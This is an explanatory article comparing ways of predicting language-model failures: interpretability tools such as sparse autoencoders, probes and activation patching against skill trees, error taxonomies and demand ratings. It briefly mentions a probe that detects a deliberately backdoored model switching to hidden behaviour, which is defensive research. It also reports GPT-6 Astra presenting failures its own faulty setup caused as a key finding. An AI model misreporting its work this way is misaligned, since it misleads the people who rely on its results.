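# Locating AI capability failures by internal mechanism rather than task category

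## What does it mean to sort a model's failures by mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, a small piece at a time. Researchers usually measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report a percentage score for each subject, such as algebra, law or coding. These topic categories describe what a question is about, which helps people choose a model for legal work, for example, but not how the model gets from the question to an answer. Two law questions can place very different demands on the model. The answer to one might depend on the wording of a statute, and the answer to the other on which of two dates came earlier.

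Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks and tries to connect them to behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey its methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether knowing how models work makes them safer. These methods could also help researchers sort a model's failures by mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which the model produces an answer. Researchers confirm a mechanism by changing those steps and observing the effect on the output. For example, a researcher could collect questions from any subject whose answers depend on the letters inside a word, the order of dates, or the word "not", and check whether the model's errors are concentrated there. If failures follow mechanisms more closely than subjects, sorting by mechanism should better predict which questions a model will get wrong.

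### From text to activations

Text reaches the model as tokens, chunks that are often whole words or parts of words. A tokenizer cuts the text up beforehand and swaps each chunk for a number from a fixed vocabulary, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts at 50,000 to 200,000 entries for a typical model. Barolo's example is "strawberry". Until recently models tended to miscount its r's, and the usual explanation is that the word arrives as a token or a few tokens instead of as ten letters. (That explanation is a conjecture, and *CharBench* (2025) is one attempt to test it at scale.)

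Each token number then becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers like because it takes little compute to analyze, has 12 layers, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which starts out as the same vector whether it appears in a sentence about a river or one about a deposit. By the last layer, the vectors in the two sentences are very different because the layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words.

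Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This running total is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own. In the river sentence, the stream for "bank" still carries the original word, plus whatever the layers have added about rivers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares each stream to a memory that components can read from and write to.

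Attention heads move information between positions, while the other main components, called MLPs, work on each position separately. A well-studied pair of attention heads handles repetition. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. One head records, at each position, which token came just before it, so the position holding C records that B preceded it. At the second B, a later head uses that record to find C and raises the odds that C comes next. Barez and colleagues report that researchers found this pair in a small two-layer model and that the mechanism gets messier in bigger ones.

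A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as one that becomes more active whenever the text is about Texas. Single neurons can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions that span many neurons. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for things that also affect what the model does. In practice, people use it for nearly anything that responds reliably to a recognizable property, and the difference causes a lot of trouble.

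The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small one, with 1,024 dictionary entries, on GPT-2 small. The sentences followed the pattern "When Mary and Tom went to (a place), Tom gave (an object) to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each of the 16 names used, at least one entry fired strongly when that name was the right answer (average activation between 30 and 52) and weakly when it was the distractor (between 0 and 7). An SAE's entries are numbered but not labelled, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which an entry fires and decide what to call it.

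### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to extract one piece of information from a model's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. Researchers could feed the activations of its first hidden layer into a classifier and test whether the classifier can learn to identify the input language. If it can, those activations contain that information.

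The logit lens needs no such training. It puts the activations from a middle layer directly through the model's final output step, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, where C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the end. The results can be unclear, since a middle layer may store information in a different format from the one the output step uses.

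Probes and the logit lens read a model's activations without changing them. To find out what a component contributes, researchers have to intervene on it. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then copy some of the activations from one run into a new run on the other input. If the answer shifts, the copied activations carried information about that difference. Munigety did this with pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, and found that copying the output of a single attention head in layer 9 closed the entire gap between the two runs.

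Ablation is a cruder method that switches a component off, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what depended on it. When Munigety removed one of the name features, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 0.67 logits, from roughly 3.7, on prompts where that feature's name was the answer. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the scores become probabilities.) The preference hardly changed on other prompts.

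### Five ways to group the same questions

A user might ask a model how many r's are in "strawberry", how many strawberries are in six boxes of twelve, or which US states have names that end in a vowel.

Sorting by topic puts the question about boxes under arithmetic, the one about states under geography, and the one about r's with the benchmark's spelling puzzles. Sorting by similar wording puts the two strawberry questions together. Both methods separate the question about r's from the one about states, although both questions depend on letters.

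Co-failure sorting takes a table of many models' right and wrong answers and groups the questions that the same models get wrong, regardless of the questions' content. The question about r's and the one about states would land in the same group if models that miss one tend to miss the other. That would suggest a shared cause but not prove it, because models can also miss the same questions when those questions are hard in general or the answer key is wrong.

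To sort by active internal features, a researcher runs each question through the model, records which SAE features fire, and groups questions that share features. The Competency Gaps method works roughly this way. To sort by a causally tested mechanism, the researcher must also change the internal steps that the questions supposedly share and show that all the answers change in the expected way.

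*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes such a test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized this completion, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found a group of features for Texas that were active between the prompt and the answer. When they suppressed that group and activated the features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the intermediate step, at least on this prompt, though the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

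This is good evidence, but it takes a lot of work to produce. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Nobody can sort a ten-thousand-question benchmark this way by hand. Feature-based sorting is attractive because it scales, but it is tempting to treat its groups as if someone had already tested what causes the failures.

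A feature that is active on a prompt is not necessarily part of the mechanism that produces the answer, as Munigety's name features show. They meet the usual standard for a good feature, since each fires for its own name and not for others. Yet after Munigety ablated fifteen of them at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each feature serves one name. Most of the fifteen were presumably almost inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Two other results from the same experiments are stronger evidence. Of ten features that Munigety removed one at a time, the two most selective had the two smallest effects. And when Munigety reworded the prompts (such as changing "went to" to "arrived at", or "Tom gave" to "it was Tom who handed"), the features fired much as before, but the average effect of removing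 one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A researcher who grouped questions by those features would have missed this change.

A related weakness of probes is that they can detect information the model does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on the final layer, using trials in which a model had picked the wrong answer. The probe recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes scored well on properties that the model did not need for its task. A probe may also detect something other than what its label suggests. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe that seems to detect grammatical category may be recognizing individual words, since a probe that recognizes the word "table" can label it a noun.

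Interventions can mislead in the other direction, by missing information that the model uses. When a researcher removes that information, a backup route may take over and keep the answers the same. Barez and colleagues warn about this and add that a circuit (the set of connected components that researchers identify as carrying out a behavior) typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in that behavior. So even a causally tested mechanism is usually a partial account.

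### What counts as predicting better

If the goal is only to forecast failures, their causes may not matter, because a signal can predict a failure well without causing it. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detects when a deliberately sabotaged model is about to switch to its hidden bad behavior, and using it doesn't require knowing how the sabotage works. The probe's AUROC is above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

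A correlation that held on the inputs used to train a model or predictor may not hold on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training inputs. A correctly identified mechanism is more likely to hold. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical example about translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to become masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a certain neuron leads the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Both interpretations make the same predictions on sentences like those in the training data, and they differ only on out-of-distribution sentences about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man. Lee and colleagues consider this kind of prediction the strongest test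 of an interpretation. They also require that other researchers can reproduce the interpretation and that an experiment could prove it wrong. They rate four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, and none meets all three requirements.

A simple way to compare methods of sorting questions can be to test how well each one predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Each forecast is a probability that the model will get a given question right. The mean squared error, also called the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. One method predicts better than another if it gives lower error on questions that weren't used to build the forecast. The questions have to be new because, with enough features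 to choose from, almost anyone can find a grouping that fits the failures already on record.

Internal evidence has to predict failures better than topic labels do, and better than any predictor that reads only the text of the question. The second comparison is harder than it looks because, as *Before the Choice* points out, the complete input to a deterministic model constrains everything that happens inside it afterwards. The activations therefore hold no extra facts about the question, but they can show how this particular model has represented it. A text-only predictor would have to infer that from the model's past successes and failures.

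Suppose a model is tested on two topics with 200 questions each. In each topic, 50 questions require knowing the letters inside a token and 150 don't. The model gets 30% of the letter questions right and 90% of the others, so it answers 15 + 135 = 150 questions correctly in each topic, or 75%. Scores by topic therefore show no difference between the two.

Someone who forecasts by topic gives every question a 75% chance of a correct answer. The squared error is 0.0625 for the three quarters of questions the model gets right and 0.5625 for the rest, which averages to 0.1875. Someone who forecasts by mechanism gives the letter questions a 30% chance and the others 90%. The average squared error is then 0.21 for the letter questions and 0.09 for the others. Letter questions make up a quarter of the total, so the overall error is 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.12. The topic forecast has an AUROC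 of 0.5 because it gives every question the same probability and so can't rank them, while the mechanism forecast has an AUROC of 0.80.

If 80% of the questions in a third topic need letters and the two success rates carry over, the mechanism forecast for that topic is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%. A forecast based on the old topic averages would be 75%.

| Invented example | Error on the first two topics | Forecast score for the third topic | Error on the third topic |
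|---|---|---|---|
| Topic average | 0.1875 | 75% | 0.3525 |
| Mechanism | 0.12 | 42% | 0.186 |
| Person tagging "needs letters" | 0.12 | 42% | 0.186 |

On the third topic, the topic average does worse than forecasting 50% every time. The example assumes that the 30% and 90% figures hold on new material. If the letter questions in the third topic involved much longer words, the mechanism forecast could also be badly off.

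The bottom row of the table poses a problem for interpretability, because a person who reads each question and tags it "needs letters" gets exactly the same improvement without looking inside the model. The tag is a guess, from the text alone, about what the question demands, so it is neither a topic category nor internal evidence. Good tags take some care. *SubTokenTest* (2026) notes that many practical tasks, and even some in popular benchmarks, depend on what is inside a token, and that this is easy to overlook. Still, a careful person with a list of such demands could tag the questions, and so could another language model. Internal evidence therefore has to outperform these tags as well as the subject headings.

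Sorting by mechanism could improve on the tag by finding differences that the tag hides. In the invented example, the 50 letter questions in each topic might fall into two groups. The model might get 60% right on 20 questions about words whose spelling it has picked up, and 10% right on 30 about other words, which still makes 15 right answers. A probe that could tell the two groups apart before the model answered would reduce the error from 0.12 to 0.105, a modest but real gain over the tag. But if the words whose spelling the model had picked up were the common ones, a predictor that counted how often each word appears in ordinary text might find the same split.

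Few comparisons are this strict. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's ongoing problems. They also cite a test by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave under changed circumstances. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

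## How well do human-made categories predict failures?

An internal method should be compared with the best human-made categories, which are better than subject headings. Researchers have also sorted questions by the skill each one needs, sorted wrong answers by the kind of mistake, and rated questions by how much of each ability they demand. None of these schemes requires access to a model's activations. Language models now do most of the labelling, but people design the schemes and can read and dispute any label.

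### What an average leaves out

The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score predicts the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

Scores by topic are more useful. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its researcher Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the lower overall score, 164, but the higher one for software engineering, 167. Someone who chose a coding model by the overall score would have picked the wrong one. (Both are already behind: Fable 5.2 set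 a record of 174 on the same index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.)

Accuracy still varies widely within a topic. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of its questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

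Even a gap of 26 points only slightly improves predictions of single answers. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, a forecaster who knows only the overall average, about 62%, gets a squared error of 0.235. Knowing both averages lowers the error to 0.218 and gives an AUROC of about 0.64. Most of the uncertainty is about which trigonometry questions the model will miss, which can't be predicted from the trigonometry average.

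A benchmark's name may also be a poor guide to the abilities its questions require. Zhou and colleagues rated the questions in twenty benchmarks and found that a set of Civil Service Examination questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also requires a good deal of several other abilities. A low score could therefore come from a weakness in any of these abilities.

### Growing a tree of skills

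EvalTree replaces the subject headings with a tree of skills. For each question, a language model writes a short description of the ability needed to answer it, leaving out the question's specific content. Another model turns the descriptions into vectors, with similar descriptions close together. A clustering program then splits the questions into groups and keeps splitting them until every branch ends in a single question. Finally, a language model works back up the tree, writing a description of each group that summarizes the descriptions below it.

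To find a model's weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues attach its right and wrong answers to the tree and look for groups where accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the user picks. If the threshold is 60% and the model gets 9 out of 20 questions right in a group, that could easily be bad luck, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly about 13% of the time. If it gets 45 out of 100, bad luck is very unlikely. The program also checks the subgroups. If a model is weak at algebra only because it is very bad at abstract algebra, then "algebra" is the wrong description of the weakness, and the program keeps going down the tree.

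In a large tree, some groups may look weak by chance, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests they run, so their results on new questions matter most. They split MATH at random, found weaknesses on one part and measured accuracy on the other, using two models with 8 billion parameters each. They compared EvalTree with two other methods that use language models. TextDiff has a language model describe how some questions that the tested model passed differ from some that it failed. QualEval draws up a flat list of, for example, twenty abilities and assigns questions to them. A good method should find weaknesses on which accuracy is low, and accuracy was consistently lowest on those that EvalTree found.

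The true weaknesses of real models aren't known, so Zeng and colleagues also generated fake test results in which ten chosen skills had lower scores. They then checked how well each method recovered the affected questions. EvalTree usually did better than the best result from either of the other two methods.

A language model then wrote new practice questions aimed at the skills where Llama 3.1 8B was weak. Training on them raised its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of questions about mathematical reasoning in general. So the categories identify weaknesses that training can reduce, although this result doesn't show what was wrong inside the model beforehand.

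The main comparisons are with other automatic methods, not MATH's own subject headings, so they don't show how much a skill tree adds to a plain list of topics. The tree is also the same for every model, and only the scores attached to it differ. Zeng and colleagues mention model-specific trees as future work. In the earlier example, a language model would probably describe the question about r's in "strawberry" as counting letters, and the one about states whose names end in a vowel as recalling geography. If the model being tested missed both because it couldn't access the letters, the two failures would appear in different parts of the tree despite having the same cause.

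A model may also score poorly on a group because of how answers are graded. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between two answers, and Zeng and colleagues also built a tree for it. In one group, which the tree described as inclusive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The group contained many toxic requests, and GPT-4 ranked low because it refused them while voters tended to prefer models that complied.

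### Sorting the mistakes instead of the questions

A model can fail a question on differential equations because it misread the question, slipped in the arithmetic or applied the wrong rule. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives its error categories from the wrong answers. In the ErrorMap method, a language model analyses each wrong answer alongside the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against the list, and writes a short label for the first major error, because later errors often follow from it. It then groups the labels into categories, batch by batch, and assigns every error to one of them.

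Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas, a set of 17 error categories, by applying their method to 83 models and 35 datasets, which include medical questions, tables, code and calls to software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by missing required elements, where a model leaves out something the question asked for, and then computation errors. They think researchers have neglected omissions, given how common these are. Sorting failures by subject would not reveal this weakness, since a model can leave out a required detail in a diagnosis as easily as in a program.

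ErrorAtlas can't predict failures on its own, because an analyst can only label an error after the model has made it. A developer might learn that a third of a model's failures are omissions without learning which future questions will cause one. To predict that, the developer would also have to link kinds of mistake to features of the questions.

Some work on agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps, gets closer to this. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty types of error from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters, such as tool mistakes, planning failures and losing track during long tasks. Of the benchmarks they discuss, ToolScan classifies what is wrong with the model's output, such as an incorrect argument value, while NoisyToolBench classifies what was unclear in the user's instructions. Models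 tested on NoisyToolBench tended to make up a missing required detail instead of asking for it. Anyone can check a request for missing details before the model sees it, so this category could be used to forecast failures.

Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that separate teams of annotators arrived at overlapping categories. This overlap is decent evidence that the categories aren't arbitrary, but people who read the same kind of transcript may well agree about what they see and still know little about what causes the failures.

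One of their examples shows how easily a category can mislead. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks with many constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met any single constraint far more often. Albayaydh and colleagues count this as a failure to satisfy constraints jointly. But a model that met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time would meet all ten about 0.6% of the time, with no special difficulty in combining them. The final score can't distinguish these explanations. (It is also an old result. Later systems that added external checkers reached about 65%.)

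ErrorMap has a similar limit because it relies on the written answer. Its category for counting errors covers cases that a model counts twice or leaves out in combinatorial reasoning. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" would probably fall there too, whether or not the two kinds of error have anything in common internally. A wrong number with no explanation would give the analyst almost nothing to examine, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly avoided tasks where models answer that way.

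### Weaknesses of current models on real work

Most of the models in these experiments are one or more generations old, and the newest ones fail in different ways. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. If so, they are also harder for people to categorize, because people can only write a category for a weakness they have noticed and can describe.

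Epoch AI has tried to describe some of these gaps by giving models its own staff's work. In the run it published in October, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgment or for picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when it had to design a graphic, even though it could see many examples of Epoch AI's style.

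In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The underlying error seems to be that Astra didn't check whether its own setup had caused the surprising result. Classifying the mistake as a weakness in AI research or experimental design would not identify that error.

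The November run included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees. Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment could happen in any subject that relies on experiments, so failures of this kind might share an internal cause. But one example doesn't show how common they are, and Epoch AI graded the finished work without examining the computation that produced it.

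Independent researchers would find an internal explanation hard to test, because the developers of Fable and Astra don't release the weights needed to read or change the models' activations. Activation patching also works best on closely matched inputs, and it isn't obvious what the matching input would be when a model misreads its own faulty setup halfway through a research project.

### Rating what each question demands

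Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of each question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared before) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

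Each question is rated on several scales rather than assigned to a topic. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for modelling minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning, whichever benchmark it comes from. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written instructions for each scale with three sample questions per level. Its ratings correlated closely with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 across the scales.

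A model gets an ability score for each demand. To estimate one, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a curve. The score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B and natural science, the curve crosses at 4.3, and the model got 62% of the questions right. Adding enough copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

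The simplest way to predict a failure is to compare the model's abilities with the question's demands. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues used the 19 numbers for each question to train a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. They did this separately for each of 15 models, from the old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%.

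They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text directly. One is another random forest, which receives the average of the vectors for the question's words. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict whether the tested model would succeed. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often the model succeeds.

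| Predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.79 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.74 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model rank questions about equally well. The fine-tuned model was ahead for ten of the 15 models, though usually by less than 0.01. Predictions from the ratings are clearly better calibrated. Once GPT-4o has done the rating, training a predictor for one model takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

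Predictions on unfamiliar tasks matter more, because nobody can compute a topic average for a task on which the model hasn't been tested, while demand ratings only require someone to rate the new questions. When Zhou and colleagues held back whole tasks from training, the AUROC of the ratings fell by about 0.03, and that of the other two predictors fell further. For o1, the ratings scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.76. In a harder test that held back whole benchmarks, the average for the ratings fell to 0.75. The drops were largest for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, at 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues report that the scores of the two text-based predictors fell drastically in this test.

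These are strong results for 19 numbers that anyone can read, but they may be partly due to GPT-4o. It has to understand a question to rate its demands, and it understands text much better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama or an average of word vectors. A better test of the scales themselves would ask GPT-4o to make forecasts directly from the same text and record of past results. If those forecasts were just as accurate, the scales would make forecasts easier to understand but not more accurate.

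It is also unclear how much the forecasts depend on the particular abilities. Zhou and colleagues expected atypicality, volume and unguessability to explain an important share of the predictability, and several of the other scales tend to rise together. A predictor could do fairly well by learning that models often fail on long, unusual, generally difficult questions. That would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't explain why a model gets one hard question wrong and another right.

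Zhou and colleagues' evidence is a correlation between ratings and failures, although they describe their explanations as causal. A causal test would have to change one demand, keep the others fixed and check whether the success rate changes as predicted. For example, someone could reword a question so that it needs less logical reasoning but the same knowledge. This doesn't require access to the model's internals.

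Other researchers have reused the scales. *Scales++* (2025) lists sixteen of them, leaving out atypicality and volume, and uses GPT-4o's ratings to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark.

An internal method is probably most promising for failures on questions that look easy on every scale. Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires almost no knowledge and very little reasoning, and the question is no longer unusual, so a predictor based on the scales would presumably forecast success. Date questions may be similar. Zhou and colleagues found that the Date Arithmetic benchmark had low demands on every scale and suggested that it may be too easy. They designed their system so that others can add scales, and someone could write one for letters inside tokens, but only after noticing that such questions cause trouble. An internal method that revealed the problem earlier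 would be valuable even if the new scale then predicted the failures just as well.

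## Can a model's own features show where it is weak?

Competency Gaps, a method from Google DeepMind and Stanford, uses a model's own SAE features as categories instead of relying on people to think of them. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) calculate how well a model does on the benchmark questions that activate each feature, which gives them scores for tens of thousands of categories.

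### From activations to a score

An SAE gives every feature an activation at every token of a question, and most of these activations are zero. For each feature, Bohacek and colleagues average the activations over all of the question's tokens, so that longer questions don't count for more.

Dividing by the number of tokens is awkward for failures that depend on a single word. Suppose a negation feature has an activation of 20 on the word "not" and 0 everywhere else. If two questions each contain one "not", a ten-token question scores 2 and a 200-token question scores 0.1, although ignoring the word could make either answer wrong.

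The method produces two scores. One of them, coverage, measures how much a benchmark exercises a feature. It is the feature's total activation over all the questions in the benchmark, divided by the total for the average feature. Some features activate more strongly than others, so high coverage doesn't always mean that the benchmark contains a lot of the corresponding material.

Performance is the model's accuracy weighted by the feature's activation:

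performance = sum of (mark × activation) ÷ sum of activations

The mark is the benchmark's own grade for the answer, from 0 to 1. Take an invented case with three questions:

| Question | Activation | Mark | Mark × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The performance score is 1/5, or 0.2, while plain accuracy is 2/3, or about 0.67. The model failed the question where the feature was most active, so the feature looks like a weakness. The third question has no effect on the score because the feature wasn't active there.

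Bohacek and colleagues combine benchmarks by averaging a feature's performance scores over every benchmark in which it was active at all. Each benchmark has the same weight, so large ones don't dominate, but a single question can matter a great deal. Suppose a feature scores 0.8 over 500 mathematics questions and is also active on just one question in a benchmark about social situations, which the model gets wrong. The combined score is 0.4, because that one question counts as much as all 500 mathematics questions together.

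The method at least requires little extra computation. Running the SAE adds about one layer's worth, which is a few percent of the total for a model with 8 billion parameters.

### What it found in five small models

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered two models and ten benchmarks. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a small Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. All five are small and well behind the best current models, but they have public weights and somebody has already trained an SAE or something similar for each of them. (For Qwen3-4B it is a transcoder, which is trained to predict a component's output from its input instead of rewriting the same activations.)

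For all five models, Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to the same ten benchmarks, which test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They also applied it to Chatbot Arena for Llama, and to five more benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and the programming test SWE-Bench.

The coverage scores were very uneven. For Llama, the features with the highest coverage included one for discussions of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. Those with the lowest included one for an assistant keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to roleplay. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 Llama features, about 1%, and every benchmark except one missed at least 30% of the features on its own. Most of these omissions don't matter, since a mathematics benchmark has no reason to include football, but some are useful to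 know about. For example, SWE-Bench had low coverage of compilation and computer security. Its source projects are consistent with this, since none of the twelve is a compiler or a security tool, and anyone can confirm that without trusting the SAE.

Performance also varied widely across features. Llama's best included features for loops in computer programs, for an assistant about to give an example, and for an assistant expressing its commitment to help. Its weakest included features with these labels:

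- historical dates and time periods
- cooking times in recipes
- code that checks for palindromes
- the addition operator
- politely rejecting or redirecting inappropriate requests

Bohacek and colleagues see several known weaknesses in this list, including time, reasoning over letters and basic arithmetic, and take the match as validation of the method. They also see a pattern in which models do well on agreeable behavior and badly on its opposites, such as rejecting a request or setting a boundary, and suggest that training models to follow instructions is partly responsible.

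The benchmarks don't support some of the conclusions a reader might draw from the labels. None of the ten benchmarks measures how well a model refuses, so a low score for polite refusal means that Llama tended to lose marks on questions where the refusal feature was active. Those questions might be about stereotyped groups, for example, and Llama might have lost marks because it chose the stereotyped answer, because it declined to answer, or because the questions were hard. None of the ten tests coding either, so the high score for program loops can't show that Llama writes good loops. A palindrome feature could fire on a competition problem about numbers such as 1221, even though the problem doesn't involve letters inside tokens.

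### Does a low score mean a weakness?

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge a "hard-question confound". A feature may have a low score because the model handles the corresponding material badly, or because the feature happens to be active on the hardest questions. They leave correcting for difficulty to future work.

Topics cause a similar problem. Llama got 42.7% of the MATH questions right, so any feature that is equally active on every MATH question will have a performance score of 0.427 on that benchmark, whatever the feature represents. If it is active nowhere else, that is also its combined score, and it will look weaker than a feature active only on an easier benchmark. The addition operator feature might have scored badly for this reason, since plus signs are more common in mathematics than in questions about social situations.

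Topics within a benchmark can have the same effect. Bohacek and colleagues motivate their method by citing Didolkar and colleagues, who found that accuracy on MATH ranged from 27% to 74% depending on the topic. If a feature were active mostly in the worst topic, accuracy on the questions that activate it would be about 27%, even if the feature played no part in the failures. To show that features add information beyond topic and difficulty, a researcher would have to compare questions on the same topic and of similar difficulty.

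To test robustness, Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions in every benchmark. The performance scores for Llama had a standard deviation of only 0.014. This suggests that scores for typical features are stable, though slightly less so than the figure implies. For an ordinary average, deleting a random fifth of the data causes about half as much variation as drawing a new set of questions, so a fairer estimate would be nearer 0.03.

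Scores for rare features are much less certain. If a model gets 60% of questions right and a feature is active on only three of them, the model will miss all three by chance about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Among 1,000 features this rare, around 64 would get a performance score of zero without representing any weakness. A researcher who sorts a large dictionary of features by score will find many of these at the bottom.

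Bohacek and colleagues also removed the 100 questions most closely tied to the 100 lowest-scoring features, and Llama's median performance score rose by 1.3%. Removing questions tied to the 100 highest-scoring features lowered it by 0.6%. The corresponding changes for Gemma were 0.5% and 0.8%.

The scoring method nearly guarantees this result. A feature gets a low score when the model fails the questions that activate it most, so removing those questions mostly removes failures. In the invented example above, removing the first question raises the performance score from 0.2 to 1. The test would probably succeed even with random activations, because the lowest-scoring features would be those that happened to activate strongly on failed questions.

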